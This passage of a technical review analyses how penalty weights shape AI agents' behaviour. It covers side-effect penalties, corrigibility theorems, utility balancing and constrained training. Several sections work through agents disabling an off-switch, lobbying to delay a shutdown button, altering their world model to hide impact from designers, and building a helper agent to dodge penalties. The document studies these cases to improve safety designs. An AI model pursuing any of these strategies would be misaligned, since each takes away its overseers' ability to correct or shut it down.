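
where the baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. States that become easier to reach don't count, so c lies between 0 and 1.

Krakovna and colleagues expect the penalty weight λ to separate side effects from intended effects. Walking through a vase saves an agent a little time, while breaking eggs to make an omelette earns it a large reward. With a suitable λ, the penalty exceeds the small gain but not the large one. The same λ would also let the agent break a vase if doing so earned as much reward as the omelette.

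They tested the measure in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares, where the main reward was 50. For each measure in each world, they tried weights of 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 30, 100 and 300 and kept the one with the highest average performance over the last 100 of 10,000 training episodes. The performance score, which the agent never saw, reflected what the designer wanted, including avoiding side effects. This search is a fair way to compare measures at their best, but it doesn't show how to choose λ when the harms are unknown, because a designer who can write down such a score already knows which side effects to avoid.

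Even the best of the eight weights could not make up for a bad measure of side effects. In one world, the agent had to push a box out of its way, either into a corner, where it would be stuck for good, or to the side, which took slightly longer. An older measure depends only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline state. The agent couldn't get back after either push, so both options had the maximum penalty of 1, and it took the shorter path, pushing the box into the corner.

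In another world, the agent passed a conveyor belt carrying sushi to a hungry customer. With no penalty, it left the sushi alone most of the time and scored 0.8 out of 1. With a relative reachability penalty measured from the starting state, it scored 0. Once the customer eats the sushi, the agent can't return to any state in which the dish exists, so it took the dish off the belt to avoid the penalty. This didn't lengthen its route, so even a small weight was enough to make interfering worthwhile. Measuring reachability against the inaction baseline instead solved the problem.

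The averaging also affects what a given weight does. Suppose a room contains many vases, each of which can be whole or broken. Without discounting, breaking the first vase puts half of all possible states out of reach, so c is 0.5. Breaking a second adds 0.25, and a third adds 0.125. At λ = 20, the penalty is 10 for the first vase and about 0.02 for the tenth. A yes-or-no cost has the same problem in a more severe form. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, which could offset the effect.

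### Attainable utility preservation

*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) replaced reachable states with achievable goals. The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals that it isn't trying to achieve, and penalises acts that change how well it could achieve them. Write Q_i(a) for the total reward the agent could collect under auxiliary goal i after taking action a. The cost is

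c = Σ |Q_i(a) − Q_i(nothing)| / Σ Q_i(nothing)

Suppose the agent has three auxiliary goals, with values of 5, 3 and 2 if it does nothing now. If breaking a vase lowers the last value to 1, the total changes by 1 out of 10, so c is 1/10. Gains count as well as losses because an agent that avoids being shut down becomes better able to achieve almost every goal, and the designer wants to penalize that.

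Because of the division, doubling all the auxiliary rewards leaves c unchanged, so the designer doesn't have to adjust λ when the auxiliary goals change. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner, who also wrote the TurnTrout post, reports tests in five gridworlds with randomly generated auxiliary goals and a default λ of 0.67. The agent never reached its goal when λ was above 1, and it began to push a crate into a corner from which nobody could retrieve it when λ was small.

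The limit was 1 because of how the episode ended. Once the agent reached the goal, it couldn't achieve any auxiliary goal, so c was exactly 1. The goal was also worth 1, so reaching it earned 1 − λ after the penalty. A designer can start just above 1 and work downwards, as Turner recommends, without searching through a million steps in which the agent does nothing. But normalising c fixes only the scale of the cost, so if the goal had been worth 10, the limit would have been 10.

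One of the gridworlds tested whether the agent would disable its off-switch. The version that learned by trial and error left the switch alone only when the weight λ was above 1. At those weights it had nothing to gain from staying on, because reaching the goal would have lowered its score. The weight that worked for other tasks failed here because the penalty it multiplied was too small. With γ = 0.996 and an auxiliary goal worth 1 for every step the agent stays on, disabling the switch is worth 250 more than being shut down. But the agent compared disabling the switch now with waiting one step, after which it could still disable it, so the difference was only 1. A version that planned several steps ahead and calculated the penalty from the later consequences left the switch alone at λ = 0.67.

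Turner mentions that the scale can also be set by dividing by the penalty for some mild action, which in an early version was making one paperclip. The impact of that action counts as one unit. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the designer sets λ to 1/N per unit, any plan with an impact of more than N units scores below doing nothing. N is then an impact budget that people can interpret. For example, if making a paperclip changes the agent's abilities by 0.01 and disabling the off-switch changes them by 0.8, disabling the switch has an impact of 80 units, and a budget of 10 rules it out.

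The designer starts with N = 1 and raises it until the agent is useful. The early steps lower the weight λ the most. Going from 1 to 2 halves it, while going from 10 to 11 lowers it by 9 per cent. Nobody knows which new plans the next increase will allow, and a designer eager for results may be tempted to keep raising N.

### Sweeping the weight in SafeLife

Gridworlds are simple enough for the designer to foresee every side effect. SafeLife is a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns reward for building patterns, removing them or reaching an exit, and its side effects are the damage to green patterns unrelated to the task. Even walking past a fragile pattern can set off a chain of changes.

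Partnership on AI trained agents with a simple penalty for each cell that changed from its starting state. It called this a bad but easy way to measure side effects that helps show the shortcomings of such penalties. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) reports that the penalty produced safe behaviour only in limited scenarios.

Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* describes what happened when experimenters varied λ on three tasks:

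- **Removing patterns.** At low weights, the exact value of λ made little difference. Above about 0.35, performance fell quickly, and side effects soon dropped to nearly zero because the agent had given up on the task. There was no good value in between, since performance fell before safety improved.
- **Building patterns.** Agents could earn a moderately high reward or cause few side effects, but not both. Every agent scored worse overall than one that did nothing.
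- **Finding the exit.** Larger weights tended to reduce side effects, but these stayed substantial at every weight. No agent reliably learned to walk through the robust yellow patterns instead of the fragile green ones.

The pattern-removal result is close to what Armstrong and Levinstein feared. A designer who started with a high λ and lowered it would see the damage return before the agent became good at its task. However, a trained agent's failure doesn't prove that no safe and useful behaviour existed, since training with this penalty may have missed it.

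The overall score in the pattern-building task also contains a hand-picked weight. It gives 75 points for full reward and up to 25 for speed, then subtracts 200 times the side effects. An agent with full marks for reward and speed would score zero at a side-effect level of 0.5. With a smaller multiplier, some of the failed agents might have outscored an agent that did nothing.

The experimenters also varied the discount factor, γ, but only in the exit task, where it had a weak effect on the overall score. In the building task they kept γ at 0.97 because agents that were still exploring usually destroyed their own patterns by accident. If a pattern lasts 30 steps, its loss counts for 0.97^30, or 40 per cent, of the reward for building it, so the agent still gains by building. With γ close to 1, the loss would nearly cancel the gain, and the agent would have little incentive to build.

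Too large a weight can also cause damage directly. Weights & Biases warns that, on boards where generators keep producing new cells, an agent may try to destroy the generators to stop the environment from changing.

Turner later tried attainable utility preservation in SafeLife, with a single auxiliary goal that a small neural network derived from random exploration. In this version λ rose during training, from 0.001 to 0.1, the opposite of Armstrong and Levinstein's procedure. Starting low makes sense in a simulator, where early damage is harmless and a heavy penalty could stop the agent from learning. Turner also tried final weights of 0.5, 1 and 5. At 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving altogether. (This version left out the division by the total value of the auxiliary goals, so its 0.1 isn't comparable with the 0.67 used in the gridworlds.)

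### Whether a tuned weight carries over

Turner's SafeLife experiments give some evidence on whether a weight still works outside the setting where the designer chose it. Turner tuned the method's settings, including λ, only on the easiest building task and then used them on all four tasks. The table compares the resulting agents with agents trained by the same algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects | Reward |
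|---|---|---|
| Building, easy levels (used for tuning) | 28% | Higher |
| Building, more green cells to avoid | 63% | Lower |
| Building, with generators producing new cells | 39% | 111% |
| Removing patterns | About 75% | Similar |

The penalty reduced side effects on every task, but by much less on some of the new ones. In a separate set of runs on easy building levels, side effects were just over half what they were without a penalty, so the figure of 28 per cent may be low by chance. These experiments date from before 2023 and used small networks in a simple game.

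A tuned weight can fail when rewards grow. Suppose a designer lowers λ to 3 and is pleased with the delivery system's behaviour. A careful round earns 4 with an impact of 1, which scores 1. Driving through the park earns 10 with an impact of 4, which scores −2. On a public holiday all fees triple. The careful round now scores 12 − 3 = 9 and the park scores 30 − 12 = 18, so the system drives through the park. The designer's test showed only that no plan available at the time gained more than 3 in reward per extra unit of impact, and at holiday fees the park route gains 6.

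A fixed maximum on reward gives some protection against large side effects. If the reward r can't exceed 10, then at a penalty weight of λ = 3, any plan with an impact above about 3.3 scores less than doing nothing, even if no one has tested the system. Testing is still useful for finding out whether the system does its job at that weight, but if a designer lowers λ until it does, plans with a larger impact can also score better than doing nothing.

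In *Low-impact agency*, a review of this research, Naiff and Goel (2023) point out that the safe range may be unstable as well as hard to find. They also doubt that people can tell when a weight is outside it, because the system may predict long-term effects that people don't. Suppose a plan earns 5 and has a visible impact of 0.5, but the system predicts a further impact of 3.5 that will appear years later. The total impact is 4, so the system will carry out the plan once λ falls below 5/4 = 1.25. The designer sees a useful act with hardly any side effects and concludes that the weight is safe.

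The designer could check the system's own value for c, which would be 4 in this example, but that value depends on the system's model of the world. Naiff and Goel argue that the system has an incentive to change its model so that its acts appear to have little impact. Raising λ strengthens this incentive, because each unit of impact removed from the estimate adds λ to the score. Hiding the 3.5 units adds 4.2 to the score at λ = 1.2 and 350 at λ = 100.

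They also describe a loophole in measures based on the agent's own abilities, such as attainable utility preservation. The agent could build a second agent that gains power for it. If the second agent acts independently, its power doesn't count as a change in the first agent's abilities, so raising λ doesn't penalize it. Measures based on the state of the world, such as Armstrong and Levinstein's measure using billions of variables, don't have this loophole because they count a change whichever agent causes it.

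## Can weights enforce a strict ranking of several goals?

A penalty on side effects gives the designer two goals to weigh, and most systems have more. A delivery robot, for example, should obey its operator, avoid hurting people, avoid breaking things and earn money. The operator may want to rank the goals strictly in that order, which is called a lexicographic ranking, so that earnings count only when two plans tie on every other goal.

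Weights can enforce a strict ranking if each goal's score has a limited range and, for every goal except the lowest-ranked, any two different scores differ by at least a known amount. The required weights grow quickly with the number of goals. If any goal above the lowest-ranked varies continuously, no weights reproduce the ranking exactly.

### The weight-gap rule

Number the goals from the top, and write s_i for the score on goal i and λ_i for its weight, so that

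U = λ_1 s_1 + λ_2 s_2 + … + λ_n s_n

Suppose two plans tie on every goal above goal i, and the first plan is better on goal i by at least d_i, the smallest difference that counts. This lead adds at least λ_i d_i to its total. On each lower goal j, the first plan can be worse by at most the full range R_j, which takes away λ_j R_j. The first plan therefore scores higher in every case if

λ_i d_i > λ_{i+1} R_{i+1} + … + λ_n R_n

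With a constraint ranked above a reward, this is the dominance condition again, where d is c_min and R is r_max − r_min.

The designer sets the weights in order, starting with the lowest-ranked goal. Suppose three goals each range from 0 to 1, with a smallest difference of 0.01, and the lowest-ranked goal has a weight of 1. The middle goal needs 0.01 × λ_2 > 1, so a weight of 101 is enough. The top goal needs 0.01 × λ_1 > 101 + 1, so a weight of 10,201 is enough.

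A score that runs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 has 101 possible levels, so the weights 1, 101 and 10,201 work like the place values of a three-digit number in base 101. Raising a digit by one adds more to the total than lowering the digits to its right can subtract.

A fourth goal needs a weight of 1,030,301, and a fifth needs more than 104 million. A 32-bit floating-point number, a common format in machine learning, can distinguish only about 16.8 million evenly spaced values. Three goals produce about a million combinations of levels, which fits, but four produce about 104 million, so rounding would erase small differences on the lowest goal. Coarser steps allow much smaller weights. With steps of 0.1, four goals need weights of 1, 11, 121 and 1,331.

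### Goals that vary continuously

Suppose the robot's safety score can take any value from 0 to 1 and ranks above an earnings score with the same range. As with the scratched vases, no weight on safety is large enough to make every difference in safety outweigh any difference in earnings, so every weight puts some pairs of plans in the wrong order.

The economist Gérard Debreu pointed out in 1954 that no numerical score can represent a strict ranking of two continuous goals. If a score did rank safety strictly above earnings, then at each level of safety, the plan with the highest earnings would score above the plan with the lowest, and the gap between their scores would contain at least one fraction (a ratio of whole numbers). Gaps for different levels of safety couldn't overlap, because a safer plan outscores every less safe one, so each level would need its own fraction. This is impossible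 because a continuous range of safety has more levels than there are fractions.

It is easier to choose weights that only have to put the best plan first, regardless of how they order the rest. Hanif Sherali and Allen Soyster showed in 1983 that such weights exist for linear problems and for problems with finitely many options. In a linear problem, some corner of the set of options is always among the best, and because there are finitely many corners, there is a smallest difference between them.

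If scores are curved, there may still be no weight that enforces the ranking. Suppose the robot loses x² on its first goal for drifting x metres from the centre of its lane, and gains x on its second by saving time. With a weight of λ on the first goal, it drifts 1/(2λ) metres, which is more than zero for any finite λ, just as a squared penalty always left some speeding.

Chance also makes goals continuous, because the probability of failing one can be arbitrarily small. Weights that strictly rank outcomes known in advance may therefore not strictly rank plans whose outcomes are uncertain.

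### Five ranked goals for an agent with an off-switch

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues set out five requirements for such an agent. It should shut down when asked, leave people free to press the off-switch, avoid pressing the switch or causing it to be pressed, build only successors that also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise pursue its task.

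Nayebi (2025) tries to meet these requirements with five weighted goals in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. In the basic setting, the agent moves once. It can switch itself off, act immediately and thereby disable the off-switch, or wait for a human to either approve the act or switch the agent off. The agent can send messages, and the agent and the human may each know things that the other doesn't.

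| Goal, from highest to lowest | Score | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off | 34 |
| Switch access | 0 if the off-switch is as likely to work as before, down to −1 | 23 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise | 22 |
| Low impact | 0 for no impact, down to −1 | 21 |
| Task | Between −B and B | 1 |

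The impact score adapts attainable utility preservation, which uses auxiliary goals, to an agent that can't observe everything. In the version published in February 2026, Nayebi adds an auxiliary goal whose value falls if anyone changes the agent's goals or weights.

The weights must fall from the top goal to the bottom one and satisfy three further conditions. Nayebi calls the weights α; with λ in its place, the conditions are

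- λ_1 > λ_3 + λ_4/2 + Bλ_5 (W1)
- λ_3 > λ_4/2 + Bλ_5 (W2)
- λ_4 > 2Bλ_5/|c_min| (W3)

where |c_min| is the smallest impact above zero.

Each condition compares the worst case for the right choice with the best case for the wrong one. For W1, the worst case for waiting is that the agent also lies, has the largest possible impact and does as badly as possible at the task. Its total is then λ_1 − λ_3 − λ_4 − Bλ_5. An agent that acts without approval can score at most −λ_1 + λ_3 + Bλ_5. Waiting wins by at least

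2λ_1 − 2λ_3 − λ_4 − 2Bλ_5

which is positive exactly when W1 holds. W2 does the same for telling the truth and lying. W3 makes the smallest possible impact cost more than the whole range of the task score, which is 2B.

The single-step theorem states that under these conditions every optimal policy waits whenever it can, leaves the off-switch alone, sends only true messages and has no impact. Among the policies that do all this, the agent picks the one with the highest expected task score. The result doesn't depend on how the human responds.

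The example weights work for B = 1 and |c_min| = 0.1:

- For W1, 34 is greater than 22 + 10.5 + 1 = 33.5.
- For W2, 22 is greater than 10.5 + 1 = 11.5.
- For W3, 21 is greater than 2/0.1 = 20.

### What the weight gaps leave open

These weights satisfy the theorem without ranking all five goals strictly. The weight on switch access, λ_2, appears in none of the three conditions, because an agent that waits can't damage the switch in this game. If switch access also changed in steps of at least 0.1, the weight-gap rule would require 0.1 × λ_2 to exceed the sum of the weighted ranges of the lower-ranked goals, 44 + 21 + 2 = 67, so λ_2 would have to be above 670, not 23.

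The difference matters if the agent meets a conflict that the game leaves out. Suppose a true message would lead someone to tamper with the off-switch and halve its chance of working. Leaving other effects aside, telling the truth lowers the agent's total score by 11.5 and lying lowers it by 44, so the agent would tell the truth even though switch access ranks above honesty.

The proof also assumes that some true message leads to no impact. But the agent acts if the human approves, and a useful act may well change one of the auxiliary goals. At the example weights, an impact of 0.1 brings a penalty of 2.1, more than the whole range of the task score. If a refusal has less impact than the act, the agent does better by choosing whichever true message makes a refusal most likely. It would then have a reason to get itself switched off, which the third requirement is meant to prevent.

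Very small impacts cause a further problem because they make |c_min| small, which requires large weights. With |c_min| = 0.001, λ_4 has to exceed 2,000. Nayebi suggests rounding impact up to the next multiple of some step. With a step of 0.1, an impact of 0.001 counts as 0.1, and a weight of 21 is enough again. But the penalty for a useful act with a tiny, unavoidable impact is then more than the task can be worth. Nayebi also suggests ignoring impact up to a tolerance and deducting only the excess. That permits small impacts, but the excess can be arbitrarily close to zero, so there is again no smallest cost to divide by.

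Rounding impacts down would solve both problems, because any impact below 0.1 would count as zero and any other would count as at least 0.1. But the agent could then have an impact of 0.09 without penalty, perhaps at every step.

In a January 2026 talk, Nayebi objected to earlier proposals because a task reward with no upper limit can outweigh any finite penalty. The five weights are also finite, and they enforce the ranking only because the task score can't exceed B.

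Nayebi also proves that no single reward function can meet all five requirements in every environment of a certain class. In these environments, the agent can switch itself off for zero reward, or rewire its reward so that every later step gives more than twice the previous maximum. Some catastrophic states also carry a positive reward. Nayebi writes that the weight gaps avoid this result, but a weighted sum of five scores is itself a single reward function. If rewiring could more than double that sum and the agent counted the larger amounts as reward, it would rewire. The single-step theorem avoids this problem because the agent in its game can't rewire its reward.

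### When the agent learns the scores

A trained agent has only estimates of the five scores and may not plan perfectly. Nayebi's second theorem limits how often such an agent fails, where failing means acting without approval, switching itself off, lying or having an impact. The limit depends on three margins, one for each condition:

- Δ_1 = 2λ_1 − 2λ_3 − λ_4 − 2Bλ_5
- Δ_2 = 2λ_3 − λ_4 − 2Bλ_5
- Δ_3 = |c_min|λ_4 − 2Bλ_5

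Let the planning error be the most that a better policy could add to the agent's expected utility. Let the model error be the largest gap between learned and true utility in any situation. Write ε for the planning error plus four times the model error. The theorem is

probability of failure ≤ ε(1/Δ_1 + 1/Δ_2 + 1/Δ_3)

To prove the theorem, suppose the agent lies with probability p. Replacing each lie with a true message would raise expected utility by at least pΔ_2. Given the errors, no change of policy can raise it by more than ε, so p is at most ε/Δ_2. The same argument bounds the probabilities of the other failures, and adding the three bounds gives the theorem.

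For the example weights, the margins are 1, 21 and 0.1, so the probability of failure is at most (1 + 0.048 + 10)ε, or about 11 times the error. To keep this probability below 1 per cent, ε has to be below 0.0009, on a utility scale that spans 158 points from the worst possible total to the best.

Most of the factor of 11 comes from the margin of 0.1 on impact, and larger weights widen that margin. Weights of 70, 42, 41, 40 and 1 give margins of 16, 40 and 2, and the factor falls to 0.59. But larger weights also magnify errors in the scores. If each score can be off by e, the total can be off by 101e with the original weights and 194e with the new ones. Even so, the limit on failure falls from about 4,460e to about 460e. With |c_min| at 0.1, no choice of weights brings the limit below about 240e, so a limit of 1 per cent requires every score to be accurate to about 0.00004.

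In the theorem, model error means the largest error in any situation. Nayebi's abstract describes the scores as learned to a given mean-squared error, which is a much weaker condition. An error of 10 in one situation out of a hundred million adds only 0.000001 to the mean-squared error. An agent that searches for high scores may be especially likely to find such situations.

Corrigible behaviour can also have bad results. In Nayebi's example, acting is worth −2 and shutting down is worth −1. If the human approves every request, a corrigible agent asks, gets approval and scores −2. An agent that makes no errors has an expected task score of at least zero if shutting down is worth at least zero on average and the human always switches the agent off when that is better than letting it act.

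### The limit on longer tasks

Nayebi's third theorem extends the game to many rounds and discounts later ones by γ. It also covers agents that create other agents, provided that each new agent inherits the five goals and their weights. The theorem again limits the probability of failure, but only if every margin exceeds

2 × B_max × γ/(1 − γ)

where B_max = λ_1 + λ_2 + λ_3 + λ_4 + Bλ_5. This threshold is the most that a different choice now could change the total of all later rounds. Because B_max includes the safety weights, raising a weight to widen a margin also raises the threshold.

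The paper doesn't work out the consequence, but it takes only a few steps:

1. |c_min| is at most 1, so the third margin, |c_min|λ_4 − 2Bλ_5, is less than λ_4.
2. The weights λ_1, λ_2 and λ_3 are all larger than λ_4, so B_max is greater than 4λ_4.
3. The third margin can exceed the threshold only if λ_4 > 8λ_4 × γ/(1 − γ).
4. Dividing by λ_4 gives γ/(1 − γ) < 1/8, so γ must be below 1/9.

The other margins lower the limit on γ further. If t is the threshold, the third margin requires λ_4 > t, so λ_2 and λ_3 are also above t. The first margin requires λ_1 > λ_3 + λ_4/2 + t/2, which is more than 2t. B_max is therefore more than 5t, and substituting the definition of t gives γ < 1/11. The table shows how the limit falls when the smallest impact is less than 1.

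| Conditions included | Smallest impact | γ must be below |
|---|---|---|
| Third margin and the order of the weights | 1 | 1/9 |
| All three margins | 1 | 1/11 |
| All three margins | 0.1 | 1/92 |
| All three margins, with the example weights | 0.1 | About 1/2,000 |

At γ = 1/9, a reward counts for 11 per cent of its value after one step and about 1 per cent after two. Experiments with trained agents often use a γ of 0.99. The threshold is then 198 times B_max, but no margin can be larger than 2B_max.

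An appendix to the July 2025 version gives much higher limits on γ. Nayebi argues there that suitable weights exist for any γ below both 1/2 and |c_min|/(2 + |c_min|). If the smallest impact, |c_min|, is 1, the limit is 1/3. The calculation raises one weight at a time. But when λ_4 rises, the three weights above it may have to rise too to stay larger, and B_max then grows by at least four times as much as λ_4.

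For higher values of γ, the appendix recommends clipping the reward. Clipping the task reward reduces only B and leaves the safety weights in B_max. Clipping the combined score to between −M and M doesn't work either when γ is 1/2 or more, because no single-step margin can exceed 2M and the threshold is at least 2M. The July version also suggests widening the weight gaps as γ approaches 1, but that raises the threshold too.

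Even when γ is small enough, the theorem's limit on failure becomes useless within a few rounds, because it divides the error by γ^t in round t and adds up the results. With γ below 1/11, the sum over ten rounds is more than 2.5 billion times the error.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so failing it doesn't prove that an agent would misbehave. But later rewards can outweigh the penalties. Suppose the human is about to switch off an agent with the example weights, and a switched-off agent scores zero for deference in every later round. If the agent disables the switch, it loses at most 68 for deference, 23 for switch access and 21 for impact, or 112 in total. It can then score 34 in every later round by waiting for approval, even though the human can no longer stop it. Leaving the task score aside, disabling the switch is worthwhile once γ is above about 0.77, and at γ = 0.99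 the later rounds are worth 3,366.

Raising the weight on deference wouldn't help, because it raises the later scores too. The designer could remove this incentive by giving a switched-off agent full marks for deference in every later round. This works by making the later rounds equal in value, so it doesn't rely on a large weight.

The theorem's other two guarantees are also weak. One concerns a meter of lost human control that runs from 0 to 1. If the agent doesn't fail, the probability that the meter passes a level L within T rounds is at most e^(−L²/2T). For a level of 0.5 and ten rounds, that bound is 98.8 per cent.

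The last guarantee is that people do at least as well as they would by shutting the agent down immediately. It requires the expected task score in every safe situation to be at least B, the maximum possible, and even then the formula permits no error. The proof treats shutting down as if it could be worth B in every round, so assuming it is worth zero would give a more useful result.

Nayebi now makes more modest claims about current systems. In the July 2025 version, he called the framework implementable and proposed ways to measure each score in a language model, such as using the probability of a stop token for deference. In the February 2026 version, he says the results are not a ready-made solution for current language models and presents them as a guide to what developers should measure. The condition on the margins is the same in both versions.

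### Balancing incentives instead of outweighing them

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, removes the agent's reason to resist instead of outweighing it. In the running example, an agent in a simulated factory makes ten cars per step. Petrol cars earn 2 each until people press a button to stop their production, and −2 each afterwards. Electric cars always earn 1 each. If the agent does not interfere, people press the button after six steps. The agent can also make nine petrol cars in a step and use the remaining capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press.

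The agent plans perfectly, and it lobbied for a later press whenever lobbying had any effect. It could earn 20 per step before the press and only 10 afterwards. Holtman then changed what electric cars earned after the press. When they earned 1.5, the agent still lobbied for a later press, and when they earned 2.5, it lobbied for an earlier one. When they earned 2, it didn't lobby at all, because it could earn 20 per step both before and after the press.

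A penalty would have to exceed the agent's net gain from lobbying. If one lobbying step delayed the press by five steps, the agent would gain 50 and lose one petrol car worth 2, so the penalty would have to exceed 48. It would also have to apply to every form of lobbying that the agent could find. A balanced reward removes the gain from all of them at once.

The balance has to be accurate, though. If electric cars earned 1.95 after the press, the same five-step delay would gain 2.5, which is more than the 2 it loses. More effective lobbying makes smaller errors worth exploiting.

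Setting the balance in advance also requires people to fix the later rewards before they know what they want to change. If they choose the rewards when they press the button, the agent has a reason to try to influence that choice. Holtman adopts a solution from Stuart Armstrong, in which the agent calculates the balancing amount when the button is pressed. Suppose it expects a further 200 in reward without the press and 120 with it. It then receives a one-off 80, so the press doesn't change its expected total.

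Balancing doesn't depend on a known maximum reward, because the balancing amount grows with the reward. But if the agent calculates that amount as 85 instead of 80, it gains 5 by getting someone to press the button. Outweighing, with a weight well above the threshold, tolerates errors of that size but fails if the reward is larger than the designer assumed.

In the January 2026 talk, Nayebi criticised Armstrong's balancing method because agents that use it don't have to build successors that obey shutdown commands. Holtman set out to solve that problem and reports proofs that his construction meets all five requirements, plus a sixth, in a large class of non-hostile environments. Nayebi's February 2026 paper describes its framework as the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game, but doesn't cite Holtman. Holtman and Nayebi model the agent and its environment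 differently, so their guarantees are hard to compare directly.

Holtman warns that forces in a hostile environment could break the safety features, and mentions a later paper with an agent that meets every requirement but is still less corrigible than people would like. The forum post *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* describes a more general problem. It starts with the condition that an agent should never give up any utility to change the probability of a given event, such as someone pressing a button. It then adds a second condition and constructs a choice among four actions where the two conditions together produce circular preferences. A balancing method meant to work everywhere would have to drop one of the conditions.

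Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) discusses a different ranking, in which the AI's primary goal is to be turned off. An agent with this ranking would have no reason to resist shutdown. But if the ranking were strict and the agent could reach its own off-switch, it would turn itself off before doing any work. Under Nayebi's deference score, by contrast, an agent loses a point for switching itself off.

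## Can the weight be learned during training?

A designer who can't work out λ in advance can have the training program adjust it. The designer sets a budget for the average cost, and the program raises λ when the measured cost is over budget and lowers it when the cost is under. This method, called primal-dual training, is common in safe reinforcement learning, and researchers have also used it on language models since 2023. It often works, but λ and the policy can oscillate instead of settling, and many of the method's guarantees apply to the average of all the policies produced during training, not to the final one.

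### How the weight and the policy chase each other

Each round of primal-dual training has three steps:

1. Run the current policy and measure its average cost.
2. Raise or lower λ in proportion to the amount by which that cost is over or under budget, but never below zero.
3. Adjust the policy to increase r − λc at the new λ.

The agent chooses between a safe act, with no reward or cost, and a risky act, with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. It takes the risky act with probability p. Its average cost must not exceed 0.3, and λ* = 1. In each round, training adds four times the excess cost to λ, then adds (1 − λ)/4 to p, where 1 − λ is the risky act's value at the current weight. Training starts with p = 0.5 and λ = 0.6.

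- **Round 1.** The cost is 0.2 over budget, so λ rises by 0.8 to 1.4. The risky act is now worth −0.4, and p falls to 0.4.
- **Round 2.** The cost is still 0.1 over budget, so λ rises again, to 1.8, although 1.4 was already more than enough. p falls to 0.2.
- **Round 3.** The cost is 0.1 under budget. λ comes down to 1.4, which is still above 1, so p keeps falling, to 0.1.
- **Round 4.** The cost is 0.2 under budget, λ drops to 0.6, and p rises to 0.2.

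Two more rounds bring p back to 0.5 and λ back to 0.6, and the cycle repeats. Smaller steps slow the cycle, but the swings stay about as wide. If training updates λ and the policy at the same time, each from the other's old value, the swings grow by about 40 per cent a round until p or λ hits a limit. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) show in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* that this outward spiral occurs in a general class of problems where each side's payoff is linear.

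Diminishing returns can damp the swings. Suppose the robot with a speed limit of 3 earns 10x − x² at speed x and drives at its best speed for each λ. If each update adds the excess speed to λ, then λ goes 0, 2, 3, 3.5 and the speed goes 5, 4, 3.5, 3.25. They approach 4 and 3 without overshooting. But if each update adds four times the excess, the speed alternates between 5 and 1 forever.

Even in the smooth version, the robot exceeds the limit in every round, because λ starts too low and approaches λ* from below. Starting at λ = 8 would keep the robot under the limit throughout, at speeds of 1, 2, 2.5 and 2.75. But a heavy penalty early in training can teach an unskilled agent to avoid the task.

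### Why the average can comply when the last policy doesn't

Over one cycle of six rounds, the agent's probabilities of taking the risky act are 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. Their average is exactly 0.3. This has to happen, because λ changes by four times the excess in each round, so if λ ends where it started, the excesses must sum to zero. More generally, the average excess over T rounds can't be more than

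(final λ − initial λ) / (step size × T)

As long as λ stays within some range, this shrinks towards zero during training, but it puts no limit on any single round. A designer who stops after round 6 gets an agent that takes the risky act half the time.

The average violation can also take a long time to fall to an acceptable level. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) cites a bound on the average violation for one common kind of policy update. The bound is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes sixteen times as many rounds.

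The designer can use the average policy itself by saving the policy from every round and picking one at random each day. For a small agent this is only awkward, though on some days the robot follows a policy known to exceed the budget. For a large language model, storing hundreds of versions takes a lot of space, and averaging their parameters doesn't produce the average of their behaviour. Developers instead release the last version, or one they pick by testing.

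### Damping the swings

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) sets λ with a PID controller, a method from control engineering. The standard λ is a running total of past excesses, which engineers call integral control. It tends to overshoot because the total stays high after the cost has fallen back within its limit. A PID controller adds a proportional term, which responds to the current excess, and a derivative term, which responds to how fast the cost is rising.

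The table shows the same example with a proportional term of twice the current excess added to the accumulated total.

| Round | λ (standard) | Risky acts (standard) | λ (with proportional term) | Risky acts (with proportional term) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.6 | 50% | 0.6 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.4 | 40% | 1.8 | 30% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 20% | 1.4 | 20% |
| 3 | 1.4 | 10% | 0.8 | 25% |
| 4 | 0.6 | 20% | 0.7 | 33% |
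| 5 | 0.2 | 40% | 0.95 | 34% |
| 6 | 0.6 | 50% | 1.13 | 31% |

The extra term makes λ fall as soon as the cost does, and the swings gradually stop. It also adds more settings to tune, and the right values depend on how quickly the policy responds.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2021) makes use of the swings in λ. The agent observes the current λ as part of its state and learns what to do at every value. After training, λ keeps changing in response to the agent's costs. In the running example, the agent learns to take the risky act when λ is below 1 and the safe act otherwise. If λ starts at 1 and changes each day by a tenth of the excess, a risky day adds 0.07 and a safe day subtracts 0.03. The agent then takes the risky act on the second, fifth and eighth days, and λ is back at 1 after ten days.

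No fixed weight could produce that pattern, but the method needs a reliable measurement of cost after deployment. It also meets the budget only over time, so it suits a limit on wear or energy use better than a ban on breaking vases.

### Early results with trained agents

*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) found that the best fixed weight varied between robot tasks and proposed learning the weight λ instead. Its method updates the estimates of future reward fastest, the policy more slowly and λ slowest, so the policy has time to adapt to each value of λ before the value changes. This helps when the best policy changes gradually with λ, as in the speed example, but helps less when the best policy jumps, as it does in the 30 per cent example when λ passes 1.

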